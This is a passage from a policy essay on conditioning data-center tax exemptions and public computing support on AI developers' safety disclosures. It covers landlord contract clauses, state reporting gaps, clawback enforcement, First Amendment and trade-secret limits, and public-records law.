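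Disclosure is harder to enforce when a cloud company owns the servers, because its customers may never deal with the state. The state could require cloud companies that take the exemption to put a disclosure clause in their contracts with very large customers. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a threshold of 7 million chip-hours a year would cover any customer that used enough of a company's computing to pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A company that served such a customer without the clause would lose the exemption on the servers involved.

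A developer could try to stay below the threshold by renting chips through several subsidiaries. The AI Now Institute wants disclosure duties and penalties to apply to a parent company together with all its subsidiaries, joint ventures and special-purpose companies. Officials would then add up the whole group's chip-hours.

Developers should send their test results directly to the testing body rather than through the landlord. Google and Amazon rent computers to developers whose models compete with their own, and a developer would expect a large loss if a rival could read its results first. The landlord should be responsible only for including the clause and naming the tenant, because those are the parts it controls. If it had to repay $530 million because a tenant lied about a test, it would probably turn down the exemption or refuse to rent to AI developers.

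Even a well-written disclosure clause gives the developer a reason to move. If the landlord keeps the whole tax saving and the developer bears the whole burden of disclosure, the developer will rent from someone else. The landlord may have to lower the rent to keep the developer as a tenant.

### Utah and Tennessee

To take back a tax break, officials have to know how much the company received. Several states don't.

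Utah once required businesses to report some of their tax-exempt purchases. Utah Code's *Certain exempt sales to be reported* (2006) capped the penalty for failing to report at 10 percent of the tax involved. Utah Legislature's *Reporting of Certain Transactions Exempt from Sales and Use Taxes* (2009) repealed the reporting requirement, which had covered certain machinery and semiconductor equipment, along with its penalties. It instead required the State Tax Commission to estimate the cost of the machinery exemptions.

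The commission can't do that for data centers. Its deputy director, Jason Gardner, told The Utah Investigative Journalism Project that it can't produce estimates when only a few companies use an exemption. He also said the old reports had been unreliable because many businesses did not file them. According to a Utah Legislature document (2017), the commission has estimated other exemptions from outside data or from the forecast lawmakers used when they passed the exemption, adjusted for time. For data centers, a forecast made before the AI boom could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, as Virginia's was.

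Representative Jill Koford said lawmakers were thinking about factories when they repealed the reports in 2009. That was long before anyone built large AI data centers, so the repeal was not meant to protect AI companies. Utah's legislature passed a bill in 2026 requiring large data centers to report their water use but rejected one that would have required them to report their energy use, according to Hiatt.

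Tennessee has granted 25 data center tax exemptions but doesn't name the companies that received them. A Department of Revenue spokesperson cited taxpayer confidentiality and said the information isn't reported to the department, according to News From The States' *Nashville lawmaker proposes pause on data center tax exemptions* (2026). Representative Aftyn Behn plans to propose a three-year freeze on new exemptions, during which the department would track the cost and report on compliance.

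Tennessee's budget documents do, however, estimate the combined state and local loss for 2025 at $103.6 million, according to LeRoy and Tarczynska (2025), in *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control*. There is no public count of what each company saved, so outsiders can't tell how much the state could reclaim from one that broke its promises. The department can audit companies, and its *Application for Qualified Data center Sales and Use Tax Exemption* (2017) warns them that an audit may lead to back taxes, penalties and interest. A 2026 bill to make data centers register with the department and report their energy and water use failed in a House subcommittee.

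South Carolina won't publish even a statewide total for its tax exemption, because it says so few companies qualify that the figure would breach confidentiality. Good Jobs First argues that one total can't expose any company's tax information, WRHI (2026) reports. But if only one or two companies claim the exemption, the total could reveal what each of them saved. A state can avoid this dispute by making each company consent to publication before it gets the exemption. Confidentiality protects the company, so the company can waive it, and one that wants $530 million will usually agree to do so.

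States also need to enforce their existing reporting requirements. An evaluation for the State of Georgia had to use estimated spending for some years, partly because data centers had failed to file a number of annual reports. Virginia does not independently validate the figures companies report. Michigan has a better starting point. A company needs a certificate to get the exemption and must report to a state fund, which sends the figures on exempt purchases to the Treasury, according to Michigan Legislature's *Use & Sales Tax; Enterprise Data Center*. If a company doesn't report, the state could make it pay the tax on its next purchase, which is easier than recovering money already spent.

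### Taking the money back

A clawback deters a company only if the company expects officials to detect a violation and demand repayment. Suppose a developer could save $100 million by hiding a bad test result but would have to repay $530 million if the clawback were enforced. If officials have a 10 percent chance of detecting the violation and a 20 percent chance of demanding repayment once they do, the expected penalty is only $10.6 million. If independent checks raise the chance of detection to 80 percent and an automatic clawback raises the chance of enforcement to 90 percent, the expected penalty is about $382 million.

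States often certify a data center before it has met its investment and job targets, so they need a way to recover the money if it falls short, according to Tax Notes (2023). Many state clawbacks appear strict as written. In Virginia, for example, a company that misses its targets has to repay the tax it saved, with interest. But according to Hiatt, fewer than 31 of the 38 states with incentives have clawbacks.

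Companies also tend to do exactly what a condition measures. In Illinois, 22 of 27 subsidized data centers created exactly 20 jobs, the legal minimum, according to Hiatt. A developer that has to publish "a safety test" will probably publish one, so the contract should name the tests and specify who runs them.

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidizes American chip factories, has some of the strongest clawback terms in federal law. A company that takes the money must avoid certain research and licensing deals with "foreign entities of concern," such as companies under the control of the Chinese government. If it breaks this rule, the Commerce Department can recover up to the full amount of support it gave the company. The AI Now Institute praises the provision but says that many other conditions in the program were not binding and that officials later rolled them back.

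Officials can also give up a clawback they already have. In August 2025, the Trump administration took a stake of about 10 percent in the chip company Intel and, as part of the deal, dropped the clawback and profit-sharing terms on $2.2 billion that Intel had already received under the CHIPS Act. An administration that owns part of a company, or has promised voters a data center, has little reason to demand the money back.

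AI Now proposes to leave officials less choice by making clawbacks automatic. The clawbacks would be proportional to the breach and based on independent data such as wage records and utility invoices. A company that repeatedly breached the conditions would lose its support, have to repay it with interest and be ineligible for more.

Officials can check a developer's energy reports against the utility's own record of what it sold. No outside company keeps a similar record of a model's test results, so the testing body has to repeat some of the tests itself. It must also confirm that the developer hasn't swapped the model after testing. The developer can compute a short digital fingerprint from the file of weights, and altering even one number changes the fingerprint. If the fingerprint of the model customers use matches that of the model officials tested, the weights are the same. Developers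 often compress a model after testing to make it cheaper to run, which also changes the fingerprint, so officials would need to test the compressed version too.

Automatic penalties suit missing or late reports, which are easy to identify. Whether a developer misdescribed a test is often a matter of judgment, so the developer should get a hearing before losing hundreds of millions of dollars. The parent company should also guarantee repayment, because the government may recover nothing if the recipient is a shell company whose only asset is a mortgaged building.

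Federal agencies appear to seldom write conditions about AI into their grants. Bateyko and Levy (2025), in *One Bad NOFO?*, examined 40,514 notices of non-defense federal grants from 2009 to 2024. They found 407 that funded AI or encouraged grantees to use it, but only nine grant programs with AI-specific conditions or criteria for judging applicants. In one case, public housing officials used cameras bought with a federal crime-prevention grant to track tenants with facial recognition. The Department of Housing and Urban Development said the officials had broken no rules, because the grant did not forbid it. The department could only ban such surveillance in future grants.

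Most of these grants went to people using AI, not to companies building frontier models, so the study can't show how a leading developer would respond to a condition. It does show that much depends on the original terms. Bateyko and Levy explain that agencies can rarely add rules after funding begins and rarely recover money from grantees that stray from a program's goals. *Blank Checks for Black Boxes*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, similarly says that agencies take back money over procedural failings but almost never withhold it for breaches of a grant's substantive requirements. It recommends cutting off repeat offenders or banning them from future grants.

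An agency that hesitates to judge whether a model is safe may still be willing to stop payment because a report is missing. A disclosure condition should therefore consist, as far as possible, of duties an official can check from a list: whether the testers got access on the agreed date, and whether the developer ran every registered test and filed every score.

### Conditions on what a company says

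In the United States, the First Amendment limits what the government can demand in return for money. In 2003, Congress required groups that took federal funds to fight HIV and AIDS abroad to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court struck down that requirement for American groups by six votes to two in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). The government may decide what its program pays for and control how groups use the money, but it may not use the money to control what they say outside the program.

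This limit also applies to tax exemptions. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), the Court ruled for California veterans who had lost a property-tax exemption because they refused to sign a loyalty oath.

A government that gives a developer computing time to train a model can therefore require a report on that model with little legal risk. It would probably lose in court if it required the developer to publicly endorse the government's views on AI risk. A duty to publish reports on all the developer's models, including those trained without public help, falls between these two cases. Chief Justice Roberts admitted in the 2013 case that the line is unclear, because the government can always define its program more broadly.

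Access for testers is easier to defend than a duty to publish. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that cut off federal money to universities if their law schools did not give military recruiters the same access as other employers. The law mainly regulated the schools' conduct rather than their speech, and Congress could have required the access directly. A condition that lets officials test all of a company's frontier models is more like that law than like an oath. A lawyer for the company would reply that preparing a report for the testers is still speech. The agency should therefore ask for access and data first and require as little written explanation as possible.

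Courts are more likely to let governments compel businesses to disclose facts than opinions. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can generally require a business to include factual and uncontroversial information in its advertising, as long as the duty isn't too burdensome. Courts disagree about how far this rule extends beyond advertising. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit appeals court blocked a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation. The court thought the reports would force companies to take positions on controversial subjects. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided the same year, the court blocked a duty to assess how online services might expose children to harmful content, even though the assessments would have gone to the state, not the public.

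Energy use and test scores are facts, but a paragraph on how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe looks more like the reports in the Ninth Circuit cases. A condition can require developers to disclose the scores, the test method and any incidents, and leave the assessment of risk to an independent reviewer, who is also a better judge of it than the developer.

The first major case about AI disclosure concerns training data. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of the data they used. The developer xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets without payment. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, because xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The ruling is encouraging for governments, but it is an early decision by one judge.

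A disclosure condition is easier to defend against trade-secret claims than AB 2013, because the company receives something in return. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide company had no claim over data it submitted in return for permission to sell its product, if it knew when it submitted the data that the government might disclose it. The company did have a claim over data it submitted while the law promised secrecy. An agency should therefore list everything it may publish in the original agreement.

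States also face political pressure. President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws told the Commerce Department to identify laws that might unconstitutionally compel AI developers to disclose information. It also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws that the department considers onerous. The department might treat a disclosure condition on state support the same way, even though companies can refuse the condition by declining the support.

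### When a confidential report becomes public

A developer will expect to lose more from a private report if a journalist or rival can get it through a public-records request. The exemptions in the federal Freedom of Information Act include classified information, trade secrets and confidential business information.

The leading case on business information, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), is about public support. A South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, asked the Agriculture Department how much each store in the country received from food stamps. The Supreme Court ruled that the figures were exempt from disclosure because information counts as confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has assured the owner that it will do the same. Before then, many courts had also required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive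 harm.

Developers can therefore get good protection for unpublished test results and chip counts if the agency promises secrecy in writing, but not for anything they have already made public. An agency that wants to publish a company's energy use should say so in the contract, because a general promise of confidentiality would help the company keep those figures secret too.

The government's own test results are less protected from disclosure. The business exemption covers information that an agency obtained from someone outside the federal government. If official testers discover on their own that a model can break into a power grid, their report may fall outside the exemption, except where it reveals something the developer told them. The agency might be able to classify the report or rely on the exemption for internal deliberations, but that exemption often doesn't cover facts. Congress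 could settle the matter by passing a law that specifically exempts attack instructions and details of unrepaired flaws from disclosure.

Officials can also avoid taking possession of the most dangerous material. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), scientists requested the raw data from a diabetes study. The Supreme Court ruled that the data were not agency records, because the federal agency had never obtained them, even though it had paid for the study and had a right to see them. If testers read transcripts on the developer's server and take no copies, the public-records law probably doesn't cover the transcripts. It could still cover the testers' notes, so testers should leave working attack instructions out of them.

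Public-records laws vary by state, but a state agency usually can't promise more secrecy than its state's law allows. A nondisclosure agreement between a company and a county doesn't override that law. California's SB 53 exempts developers' incident reports from the state's public-records law, along with their summaries of risks from using their own models internally. A state that wants test results in return for a tax break should first pass a similar exemption, limited to material that would help an attacker or a rival. If it exempts the whole file, residents can't find out whether the company submitted the report that its tax break depends on.
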